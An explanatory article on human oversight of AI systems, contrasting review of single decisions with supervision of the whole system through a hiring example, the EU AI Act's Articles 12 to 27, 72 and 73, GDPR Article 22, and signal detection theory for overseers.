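# Human oversight of AI at two levels: reviewing single decisions and supervising the whole system

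## Who oversees an AI system, and what each person looks at

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means assigning people to watch an AI system and step in when it goes wrong. Employers, hospitals and public authorities use it as a safeguard where a faulty output could deprive someone of a job or a correct diagnosis. Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires it for high-risk systems. These are systems for uses, such as hiring, that face the law's strictest requirements short of a ban.

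The word "oversight" covers at least two jobs. Case-level oversight means checking and correcting single outputs or decisions, as when a recruiter disregards an AI system's verdict on one applicant. System-level oversight means checking patterns across many outputs and acting on the system, or on the way an organisation uses it. An engineer who finds, after six months of use, that the verdicts have grown harsher on one group of applicants is doing this second job. A *local user* receives the output on a particular case and can accept, ignore or override it; many authors call this person an "operator". A *supervisor* reviews the system's behaviour across many cases and can change, restrict or stop its use.

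### An AI system that scores job interviews

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe a hiring case that involves both reviewing single decisions and supervising the whole system. They built it to illustrate a general framework for oversight, so it doesn't describe a particular employer or give figures for how often things go wrong.

Applicants record videos answering interview questions. One part of the AI system transcribes the answers. Another part, which its developers trained on 1,000 earlier applicants and their responses, rates each new applicant's fit for the job from 0 to 100 percent. No human takes part in the scoring. A hiring manager then uses the scores to decide whom to invite to an in-person interview, though she can ignore them.

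The system is known to transcribe poor audio less accurately, and its accuracy drops further when the applicant's first language is not English. Transcription errors can lower the score. Suppose an applicant with a Portuguese accent and a bad microphone says "I led the audit", and the system transcribes it as "I left the audit". She loses credit for something she did, and a reviewer can't tell why from the score alone.

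Three people oversee this system. The hiring manager reviews one applicant at a time. She knows how to judge applicants and has had some training in reading the score. A warning tool shows her the audio quality of each recording and the word error rate, roughly the share of words that the transcription gets wrong. As an overseer, she must judge whether each applicant's AI evaluation is adequate to use at all. If it isn't, she sets it aside and assesses the applicant herself. She also answers to a group leader for hiring successfully and quickly. Gaube and colleagues warn that she may miss an inadequate evaluation because she has many applicants and little time.

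The technician monitors the system through a dashboard and doesn't need to watch interviews. The dashboard tracks performance benchmarks, flags any that leave their permitted range, and computes several fairness metrics, which compare how the system treats different groups. He looks for changes over time, such as a shift in the ratings of one subgroup of applicants. If he finds one, he can warn the others or stop the evaluation module.

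The compliance officer reviews the problems that the others report and judges whether they are fairness issues. She too can stop the module, and she can propose a remedy.

The manager is clearly the local user and the technician a supervisor. The compliance officer is also a supervisor because she has power over the system, even though she may be looking at only a single complaint.

The case grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. In the report, *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues write that the seminar's working group on human resources had already settled on two levels of oversight, monitoring the algorithm's performance and reviewing individual matches between applicants and jobs. The group linked the first level to the risk of long-term discrimination, which shows up in the aggregate, and the second to the risk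 of a wrong verdict on one person.

### One case or many, before the decision or after it

The number of cases under review is separate from the timing of the review. The hiring example can suggest that case review happens before a decision and system review afterwards, because the manager looks at a score before she rejects anyone and the technician studies scores that have already been used.

An appeal can come after a decision has taken effect and still review only that decision. Suppose the applicant with the bad microphone scores 38, the manager rejects her, and she complains. A colleague of the manager's watches the recording, notices the garbled transcript and invites her after all. The colleague does not check whether other applicants had the same problem, and the system remains unchanged for the next applicant with a bad microphone.

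Conversely, a check can cover many cases and come before all the decisions it affects. For example, before sending any invitations for a vacancy, the employer could hold back the whole batch of scores and compare those of native and non-native speakers.

| | Before the decision takes effect | After the decision takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| **One case** | The manager checks a score before deciding on an invitation | A colleague watches the recording again on appeal |
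| **Many cases** | The employer compares a batch of scores before inviting anyone | The technician studies several months of scores |

Official guidance touches both questions, usually without separating them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the EDPS explains that people can exercise judgement during design, during real-time monitoring or in audits after a decision. It puts most weight on real-time monitoring, because an operator can then still intervene before an output takes effect. The EDPS distinguishes these stages only by timing. In a note, however, it quotes the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, who argues that remedies after the fact should allow for systemic as well as individual review. She is writing about government by algorithm, but her argument also applies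 to an employer.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) covers both kinds of later review, with separate questions on whether affected people have an accessible way to appeal and whether the organisation samples its decision logs for audit, with 10 percent as an example rate. An auditor reads single files, just as the person handling an appeal does, but the audit is system-level because its purpose is to learn from the sampled files about all the rest. The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, whose talk Langer and colleagues summarise, also distinguishes reviews that are always required from those that begin only when an affected person asks. Appeals begin only on request, so they reach only applicants who suspect that something went wrong.

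Timing also works differently at the two levels. The manager reviews a single applicant's case before or after the decision is made. The technician reviews data from past applicants, so his review comes too late for them but can protect later ones. If he discovers in June that the system has been marking down non-native speakers since March, he can stop it before it assesses the July applicants. The spring rejections stand until someone reopens them at the case level.

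### Where the common terms fall

The best-known vocabulary comes from the ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, published in 2019 by a High-Level Expert Group that the European Commission had appointed. The Commission's page for the guidelines lists the group's three approaches to oversight, and the online text *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces the definitions. A human *in the loop* can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which the group thought was often impossible or undesirable. A human *on the loop* can intervene while the system is being designed and monitors it in operation. A human *in command* can oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its social and economic effects, and can decide when and how to use it in any particular situation.

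Later writers agree fairly well on what "in the loop" means. Datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open data portal, uses it to mean that a person validates or corrects the AI's suggestion before anything happens. The meaning of "on the loop" varies much more. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) uses it for supervisors who intervene only when necessary, with no mention of the design stage. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* uses it to mean watching a system's behaviour and outputs in real time, which could describe someone following either single outputs as they appear or a dashboard.

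The meaning of "in command" has also changed. In Principle's legal commentary *Human oversight of AI systems* takes it to mean only control over a system's aggregate operation. In its example, an AI system decides on pay rises, and the overseer checks that the results stay within a defined level of parity but never examines an individual decision. The expert group's 2019 definition is broader because it includes the choice not to use the system in a particular situation. The hiring manager makes that choice whenever she sets aside one applicant's score, so to that extent she is in command under the 2019 definition but not under In Principle's.

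Johann Laux, an Oxford legal scholar who co-wrote *Keeping an Eye on AI*, sorts overseers by their influence on the outcome. A *first-degree* overseer can affect how the initial decision comes out, which Laux calls counterfactual influence. A *second-degree* overseer can only correct the decision afterwards. Meta's content moderators are first-degree overseers when their judgement settles whether a post stays online. The Oversight Board, which hears appeals against moderation decisions on Facebook and Instagram, is second-degree. In 2022 it restored a cartoon about the Colombian police that Meta's partly automated system had removed.

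Laux's distinction therefore depends on timing, not on the number of cases reviewed. The Oversight Board, which ruled on one post, and an auditor who goes through a year of logs are both second-degree overseers. Developers fit the scheme less well, because whoever sets the score at which a bank's system blocks a card payment influences every later decision without seeing any of them. Laux would decide case by case whether developers with such influence should have oversight duties.

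Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers. *Real-time* oversight halts, modifies or overrides single outputs before they do harm. *Systemic* oversight leads to changes in the AI system, such as retraining, or in the task, the people or the organisation around it, to prevent future harm. *Compliance* oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations. The first two layers differ in the number of cases and the timing, and the third differs from them in purpose. The definition of compliance oversight does not quite fit its example. The definition refers to monitoring in real time, but the example is a hospital compliance officer who uses patients' reports to order a model's retraining.

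| Term | Cases under review | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | One | Before the decision takes effect |
| Human on the loop | One or many, depending on the author | During operation; also during design in the 2019 definition |
| Human in command | Many; also one in the 2019 definition | Not fixed |
| First-degree overseer | Usually one | Before the initial decision |
| Second-degree overseer | One or many | After the initial decision |
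| Real-time layer | One | Before harm occurs |
| Systemic layer | Many | After the cases reviewed, before later ones |
| Compliance layer | One or many | Not fixed |

No row can replace another without loss, as the rejected applicant's appeal shows. The colleague who hears it is a second-degree overseer, but that label doesn't indicate that he looks at only one case. He doesn't fit the real-time layer, because the rejection has already gone out, or the systemic layer, because he changes nothing about the system. His review might count as compliance oversight if the applicant alleges discrimination, but hardly at all if she says that her microphone was broken. The hiring example of Gaube and colleagues doesn't show this gap, perhaps because no one in it is assigned to hear appeals.

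The label can also depend on which step counts as the decision. The interview system produces its scores without human involvement, so no one is in the loop for scoring, but the manager is in the loop when deciding whom to invite. If the employer began automatically rejecting everyone who scored below 50, she would no longer be in the loop for those applicants, even though the scoring software had not changed.

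### Roles, and the two halves of each role

These terms name roles, and one person can hold several. The hiring manager, for example, both uses the system to do her own job and oversees it. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who overrides a wrong AI finding and also reports that findings of this kind keep going wrong. In a small firm, the person who reads the applications might also check the monthly figures. She would then be doing both case-level and system-level oversight, and would need the information and the authority for each. Splitting the roles also carries a risk. Gaube and colleagues documented the hiring case in detail and found that responsibility could diffuse across two formally designated overseers.

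At every layer, they describe oversight as a cycle of four steps: monitor, assess the risk, decide, and intervene. The manager sees a warning that the word error rate is high. She judges that the score may understate the applicant's fit, decides not to rely on it, and watches the recording to form her own view. The technician sees that ratings for one subgroup are falling, assesses how serious the drop is, decides that the system should stop scoring people, and stops the module. Each intervention changes what the overseers see next, and the cycle starts again.

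To monitor an AI system well, an overseer must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, she needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a feasible action to take at that moment. An organisation can meet one set of needs without the other. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

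An overseer's powers also don't have to match how much of the system she sees. The EDPS checklist recommends giving operators "stop-the-line" authority, the right to halt the entire system when they suspect a systemic fault, without fear of reprisal. An operator with that right can stop the system for everyone even if she sees only one file at a time. The hiring manager has no such right, so however many garbled transcripts she finds, she can only set the scores aside one by one and report the problem to the technician and the compliance officer.

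## What the EU AI Act requires, and of whom

The AI Act assigns its duties to organisations and leaves them to decide which employee does what. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority. If a software company sells the interview system to the employer, the company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. An employer that builds the system for its own use is both.

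Both organisations will have duties once the rules for high-risk systems start to apply, in December 2027 at the earliest. Article 14 governs how the provider must build the system. The duty to appoint an overseer comes from Article 26 instead, and falls on the deployer. Most of the rules that lead to review across many cases are also outside Article 14.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the consolidated wording of 27 July 2026, which has five paragraphs.

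Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design a high-risk system, including its user interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The interview system would probably fail this requirement if the manager could see a score but not open the recording behind it. The Act sets no threshold for "effectively". Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) warn in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant.

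Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. These include risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, such as a manager treating the score as a pass mark because they have 200 applicants to review in one afternoon. This applies especially to risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, for example on training data and accuracy. Oversight doesn't replace those requirements, so the provider can't sell a transcriber that mistranscribes accented speech and rely on the manager to correct the results.

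Paragraph 3 ties the amount of oversight to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, such as the warning about poor audio. It can also, or instead, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a rule that the manager watches the recording whenever the warning appears. Either way, the provider has to identify the measures before the system goes on sale, when it knows little about how busy a particular employer's managers will be.

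Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the system must give its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate". It refers to overseers in the plural and doesn't require each to have every ability, so an employer can apparently divide the abilities between the manager and the technician.

Ability (a) is to understand what the system can and can't do and to monitor its operation, including for anomalies and unexpected performance. Overseers can exercise it on one case or on many. The manager can spot a garbled transcript in a single file, but she needs many files to tell whether the system makes mistakes about non-native speakers more often than the provider led her to expect, because even a very accurate system makes some.

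Ability (b) is to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. The manager uses this ability on a single case when she pauses over a score of 38 before agreeing with it. Finding out whether she defers too readily requires looking at many of her decisions, so (b) is relevant at both levels. The provider has to enable awareness of the bias, which is a weaker requirement than preventing it.

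Ability (c), interpreting the output correctly, applies to individual cases. The manager has to know, for instance, whether a score of 38 percent means a poor fit or only that the system had little information about the applicant. The evidence for this comes from many earlier applicants, but the provider can include it in the instructions.

Ability (d) is to decide against using the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. This ability also applies to a single case. An output can be reversed even after the decision, as when the manager's colleague hears an appeal and invites the rejected applicant after all.

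Ability (e) is to intervene in the system's operation or halt it in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar. A single case can justify a stop if the harm is immediate, as when a surgical robot moves the wrong way. For the interview system, the grounds for a stop will usually come from many scores. Either way, a stop affects every applicant still waiting. In a safe state, those applicants would presumably go to the manager without a score rather than drop out of the process.

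None of the five abilities strictly requires comparing many cases. A careful manager could exercise them all, one applicant at a time, without anyone comparing how the system treats two groups. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says Article 14 requires something broader, that people can ensure systems are used as intended. That wording comes from recital 73, not Article 14. The recital is part of the Act's preamble, which can guide interpretation but creates no duty of its own.

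Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law may exempt uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it treats the two-person check as disproportionate.

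The two-person check consists of two case-level reviews of the same match. The second officer may catch a false match that the first missed, but neither can tell from one pair of photographs whether the system produces more false matches for some groups than for others.

### Where the Act provides for review across many cases

A supervisor needs records to work from. Article 12 (European Commission, *Article 12*) requires a high-risk system to be technically able to log events automatically over its lifetime. The log must cover events that help identify risks and events that the provider and deployer need for their own monitoring. For remote biometric identification, Article 12 also lists minimum contents, including the time of each use and the identity of the people who verified the match.

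The Act has no such list for hiring. The interview system's log might record every score but not what the manager did with it, unless the provider treats her overrides as relevant events. Without a record of her overrides, the technician could see that scores for non-native speakers had fallen, but not whether the manager had been compensating for the drop.

The technician also needs to know what performance to expect. *Article 13* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that include the system's level of accuracy and its human oversight measures. The manager uses these instructions to interpret a score, while the technician gets a baseline from them, since a word error rate of 15 percent is a warning sign only if the provider measured a much lower rate.

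The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, here the employer, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The employer remains free to organise its own staff, so the Act permits the split between manager and technician but does not require it. To the extent that the employer controls the input data, it must also make sure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. For example, an employer that chooses the recording software has some control over the audio that reaches the transcriber.

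Article 26(5) contains the employer's strongest system-level duty. The employer must monitor the system's operation on the basis of the instructions and, where relevant, inform the provider. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider or distributor and the national market surveillance authority, the public body that checks products on the market. It must also suspend use in these circumstances, whereas Article 14(4)(e) only makes stopping possible.

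If the technician traces a fall in non-native speakers' scores to transcription errors, the employer can't just note the finding and keep using the system until the next software update. But Article 26 contains no rule on how the manager's observations reach whoever decides whether to suspend the system. If she has set aside 30 garbled transcripts and told nobody, the employer as an organisation may not yet see any reason to act.

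The employer must keep the automatic logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Six months of logs is enough to trace a fault found in June back to March, but may be too little for an employer that recruits once a year and wants to compare one intake with the next.

Applicants can also help detect errors. Under Article 26(11), deployers of the listed high-risk systems that make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that the system is being used on them. An applicant who doesn't know that software transcribed her interview has little reason to suspect a transcription error or to appeal.

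Some deployers must also describe their oversight in advance. *Article 27* requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. The assessment describes how the deployer will implement the oversight measures, which groups the system may harm, and what governance and complaint arrangements will apply if harm occurs. The deployer must notify the authority of the results and update the assessment when the facts change. A city council that used the interview system would have to complete the assessment, but an ordinary private employer would not.

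The provider's monitoring covers more cases than any single employer's. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data actively and systematically throughout the system's lifetime. An employer with 60 applicants may have four non-native speakers, too few to show a pattern. A provider with 50 such customers could compare 200, if it had their scores. But the article refers to data that deployers "may" provide and doesn't require them to hand over every score. The European Commission's *Recital 155* adds that monitoring after sale is important for systems that continue to learn in use, because they may behave differently from the version the provider tested.

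The data must allow the provider to evaluate whether the system still meets the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. That section includes Article 14, so the provider's system-level review must also cover whether people can still oversee the system effectively. If managers at most customers click through the audio warning, that is information about the oversight design as well as about the managers.

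Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authorities. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of several listed harms, according to the definition included in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. These harms include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by the interview system could qualify. A single case can be enough for a report. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, as Blue Note Logic's *Reporting of serious incidents* notes. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the purpose of reporting as early warning, so that authorities can identify potentially harmful patterns. An authority can combine reports from several providers, which no provider could do alone.

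| Duty | Article | Who holds it | Level of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the system so that people can oversee it | 14(1)–(4) | Provider | Both |
| Ensure that two people verify a biometric match | 14(5) | Provider, through the design and specified measures; deployer, before acting | Case |
| Make automatic logging possible | 12 | Provider | Mainly system |
| Supply instructions for use | 13 | Provider | Both |
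| Assign competent overseers | 26(2) | Deployer | Both |
| Monitor, report risks and suspend use | 26(5) | Deployer | Mainly system |
| Keep the logs | 26(6) | Deployer | Mainly system |
| Inform the people affected | 26(11) | Deployer of a system listed in Annex III | Case |
| Describe oversight before first use | 27 | Public-service deployers and some in credit and insurance | Both |
| Monitor performance after sale | 72 | Provider | System |
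| Report serious incidents | 73 | Provider | Case, with patterns visible to authorities |

### Must an overseer take part in every decision?

Scholars disagree about what kind of role Article 14 describes. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) argue that it is a mistake to equate human oversight with a human presence in the decision chain, though many people do. They redefine "in the loop" and "on the loop" by what the human causes.

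By their definition, a human is *in the loop* if the process can't produce an effective decision without her contribution. They call this role constitutive and compare it to a gate. A human is *on the loop* if the process produces decisions without her by default, but she can prevent, modify or override a decision, or change the process itself. They call this role corrective and compare it to a switch.

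A well-known scale of automation levels includes both roles. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion and otherwise carries it out. On the scale, this is one more step towards automation, but Baum and Laux see a change in kind. For example, if the manager is ill for a week, a process that needs her approval stops, while one that only allows her veto goes on rejecting people.

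Overseers in the corrective role also differ in when they act. A *synchronous* overseer can act before an output takes effect, and is the only kind who can change the result for the current applicant. The employer's check of a whole batch of scores before any invitations go out is synchronous, even if it takes a week. An *asynchronous* overseer, such as the technician with his monthly figures, changes only later decisions. An *anticipatory* overseer sets limits beforehand, such as having the system withhold a score whenever the word error rate passes 20 percent, and revises them with experience.

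Baum and Laux distinguish the overseer's way of thinking from her causal role, and either way of thinking can occur in either role. Her judgement is *complementary* to the system if she could in principle have reached it by independent means, as when the manager watches the recording before looking at the score. It is *hybrid* if it depends on the system's own way of representing the case. Their example is an intensive-care clinician whose years of working with an early-warning system have reshaped her sense of which patients are in danger. She can override an alert, but she does so partly with ideas learned from the system, which makes hybrid judgement a less independent check.

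They define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor a process and intervene to substantially reduce AI risks. They conclude that an overseer does not have to be a link in the default decision chain. A manager who has to click "approve" on every score and does so without reading it is in the loop but is not overseeing the process.

The example is convincing, but the conclusion doesn't follow from that definition alone. A well-trained manager who must approve every score, and who reads each file first, also monitors consciously and can intervene. Baum and Laux don't count her approval as oversight because they also assume that oversight is, by definition, external to the decision chain. Whether Article 14 also requires oversight to be external depends on its text.

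Article 14(4)(d) fits their view fairly well. It requires that overseers be able to override an output in a particular situation, but not that they confirm each one. Article 14 alone would allow the employer to let the system reject everyone below 50 automatically, as long as someone could oversee the process effectively and intervene when needed.

The manager in the original example is harder to classify, since she is in the loop for invitations but only on the loop for scoring. When she sets aside a score of 38, she uses the power in 14(4)(d) while making a decision that depends on her. Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles, and the Act also allows for this situation, since 14(4)(b) mentions systems that supply recommendations for decisions that people take. Article 14(4)(d) thus shows that an overseer need not be a necessary link, but it doesn't rule out her being one.

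Article 14(5) is harder to fit into Baum and Laux's taxonomy. The deployer can't act on a biometric match until two people have confirmed it. Baum and Laux classify any mandatory sign-off as a gate, however routine, so both verifiers are in the loop for the action that follows. Yet the paragraph imposes this check through "the measures referred to in paragraph 3", which are the oversight measures. The words "in addition" make it possible to read the check as an extra safeguard alongside oversight proper, but that reading is strained in an article titled "Human oversight". Baum and Laux say they aren't trying to explain the Act's own terms, so 14(5) limits how far their taxonomy can be used to interpret the law but doesn't refute the taxonomy itself.

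The exceptional character of Article 14(5) gives them some support. Where the legislators wanted a human in every decision, they wrote that into the Act. Article 26(10) also does this by barring police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the output of a system that identifies people in earlier recordings. Article 14(1) to (4) contains no similar rule. The best reading is that the Act generally requires a person who can effectively supervise the system and stop it, allows the same person to review single decisions as well, and requires such review in a few biometric cases.

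### The GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

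Article 22 of the GDPR concerns the decision about one person and binds the organisation that makes it, while Article 14 of the AI Act concerns the design of a product and binds its provider, whether or not any particular applicant was treated wrongly. Automatically rejecting applicants who score below 50 would raise an immediate problem under Article 22, because no human takes part. Under Article 14, it would call for stronger oversight measures, because these must match the system's autonomy.

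Baum and Laux argue that the AI Act's approach can protect people better than Article 22 of the GDPR. As worded, Article 22 requires only that a decision not be solely automated, so a person who rubber-stamps every output might satisfy it. Article 14 of the AI Act, by contrast, requires that effective oversight be possible.

The EU's Court of Justice has read Article 22 more strictly than this contrast suggests. In the *SCHUFA* case, which Baum and Laux cite in a note, it held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when the lender who receives the score draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, the interview score might count as the decision if the manager almost always follows it, even though she formally chooses whom to invite. How much she relies on the score would then matter under both laws, and that can't be determined from any single file.

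### When the duties start, and what changed in 2026

Article 14 doesn't yet bind the provider, although Article 22 already binds the employer. In July 2026 the EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the areas listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring. They apply from 2 August 2028 to systems connected with products that already have their own EU safety law, listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

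The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 12, 13, 14, 26 and 27. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, so artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for incident reports. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Section 1 and don't apply yet, so the reporting duty may achieve little until they do.

If the provider first sold the interview system before 2 December 2027, the Act's high-risk rules apply only after a significant change to its design. Further copies of the same model are also exempt. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The exemption is awkward for system-level oversight because a provider that finds a serious fault and redesigns the scoring module to fix it could bring the whole system under the high-risk rules, while leaving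 the module alone would not. The Omnibus recital on this point doesn't specify whether retraining a model counts as a significant change.

The Omnibus left the wording of Articles 12, 13, 14, 26 and 73 as it was. It did make several changes around them:

- Under Article 27, deployers may now refer to parts of an existing data protection impact assessment or include them, instead of writing the same material again.
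- Under Article 72, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template for the provider's monitoring plan by 2 September 2027. It no longer has the power to impose a binding template.
- Providers of systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises will send their incident reports to that office. This would include an interview system built on a general-purpose AI model from the same company.
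- For some Annex I systems, the Commission can limit requirements in Articles 9 to 15, including Article 14, where product law gives equivalent or higher protection. This power doesn't extend to the deployer's duties in Article 26.
- A new Article 4a sets conditions for processing sensitive personal data to detect bias.

The Omnibus also rewrote the general AI literacy duty in Article 4. Providers and deployers must now support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee any particular level of it. Article 26(2) still sets the stricter requirement that people who oversee high-risk systems be competent and trained.

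Providers still lack much of the technical detail on how to comply. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirement. In 2025 Langer, Lazar and Baum reported that work relevant to oversight was still in progress at the European bodies CEN and CENELEC and in an international project, ISO/IEC 42105. The Omnibus recitals cite late standards and guidance as a main reason for the delay.

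The Commission also has to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, and the Omnibus extended this task to Article 26. The Omnibus set no deadline for these guidelines, but it did set one of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on the overlap with product law. In the meantime, national authorities have begun to issue their own guidance. For example, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published its *Human oversight guideline*, which is devoted to Article 14.

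## How a local user detects a wrong output

Article 14 will require the provider to build the interview system so that the hiring manager can override a score. She will override only the scores she suspects are wrong. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that effective oversight requires people to detect errors reliably, and they count both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors.

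They propose to study this with signal detection theory, which describes how people make yes-or-no judgements on uncertain evidence. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, dates its modern form to the early 1950s, when statisticians and perception researchers developed it at almost the same time. Psychologists use it to study tasks such as hearing a faint tone or recognising a face, which have the same structure as checking an AI system's output.

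### Sensitivity and response bias

For the manager, the signal to detect is a wrong output. She can flag a score, which means setting it aside and assessing the applicant herself, or she can accept it. That makes four possible outcomes:

| | She flags the score | She accepts the score |
|---|---|---|
| **The score is wrong** | Hit | Miss |
| **The score is right** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

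The name "correct rejection" is confusing here, because the manager accepts the score. What she rejects is the suspicion that it is wrong.

The *hit rate* is the share of wrong outputs that a user flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of right outputs that she flags. Neither means much without the other, because a manager who flagged every score would have a hit rate of 100 percent without opening a file. Wixted makes the same point about memory tests, where someone who answers "yes" to every face will get all the familiar ones right, even with no memory of them.

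The theory assumes that evidence comes in degrees. A nonsensical sentence in the transcript gives the manager a strong reason for suspicion, while a score that seems a little low gives her a weak one. Right scores can also look suspicious, as when a strong applicant rambles, and some wrong scores look ordinary. In the simplest version of the theory, the strength of suspicion follows a bell curve for right outputs and an equally wide one, centered at a higher level, for wrong outputs, and the two curves overlap. The manager has to pick a threshold of suspicion and flag any output that exceeds it.

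*Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. If the manager flags wrong and right outputs equally often, d′ is 0 and her flags don't help identify which outputs are wrong.

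*Response bias* is how readily she reports an error on given evidence. A common measure is the criterion c, the distance between her threshold and the midpoint of the two curves:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A positive c means that she is reluctant to flag, and a negative c means that she flags on slight evidence.

An example that Wixted gives about recognising faces also applies here. Suppose one manager flags 84 percent of the wrong scores and 16 percent of the right ones, and another flags 98 percent of the wrong scores and 50 percent of the right ones. The first handles 84 percent of each kind correctly, while the second averages 74 percent across the two kinds and so looks like the worse judge. But both have a d′ of about 2, which means they can tell wrong scores from right ones about equally well. The second manager's average is lower because he or she has a much lower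 threshold for flagging a score.

An employer needs to know whether the problem is the manager's threshold for flagging a score or her ability to tell wrong scores from right ones. Telling her to be more critical lowers her threshold, so she catches more wrong scores but also flags more right ones. To make her better at telling them apart, the employer has to change what she sees or what she knows. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* offers some evidence that this can work. It describes two online experiments in which participants checked information that an AI system had extracted. Both the information they received beforehand and the way the screen presented the material affected how well they detected errors.

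### Why a more accurate system makes review less rewarding

Suppose the interview system produces 1,000 scores, 5 percent of them wrong, and the manager flags 70 percent of the wrong scores and 10 percent of the right ones. She catches 35 errors, misses 15 and raises 95 false alarms. Her d′ is z(70%) − z(10%), or 0.52 + 1.28, which is about 1.8. Her c is about 0.4, so she leans slightly towards accepting scores.

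Now suppose the provider improves the system until only 1 percent of scores are wrong, while the manager's two rates stay the same.

| | 5% of outputs wrong | 1% of outputs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 50 | 10 |
| Errors caught | 35 | 7 |
| Errors missed | 15 | 3 |
| Right outputs | 950 | 990 |
| False alarms | 95 | 99 |
| Share of flags that find an error | 27% | 7% |

The manager's ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones (d′) and her threshold for doubting the system (c) haven't changed. But she used to find an error in about one of every four recordings she watched. Now she finds one in about 15, so when she doubts the system, it is almost always right.

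Applicants are still better off with the second system. Even if nobody reviewed its scores, it would produce 10 wrong ones, fewer than the 15 that get past the manager under the first system. But review now takes almost as much time as before and prevents only a fifth as many errors.

A false alarm wastes only the manager's time if she then watches the recording and judges the applicant well, but if she replaces the score with a hasty guess, she may turn a right result into a wrong one. If every false alarm ended in a wrong verdict, her review would raise the number of errors from 50 to 110 under the first system and from 10 to 102 under the second. That worst case is unrealistic, but In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* notes that overseers do sometimes introduce errors into outputs that were accurate or fair.

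A sensible manager would change her threshold. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which treats checking AI-assisted work as signal detection, gives the standard formula for the threshold with the best expected result. The formula expresses the threshold as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence has to be if the output is wrong than if it is right.

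β* = [P(right) ÷ P(wrong)] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

The first factor, the odds that an output is correct, is 19 when 5 percent of outputs are wrong and 99 when 1 percent are. The manager should therefore require about five times as much evidence of an error before she flags a score from the more accurate system.

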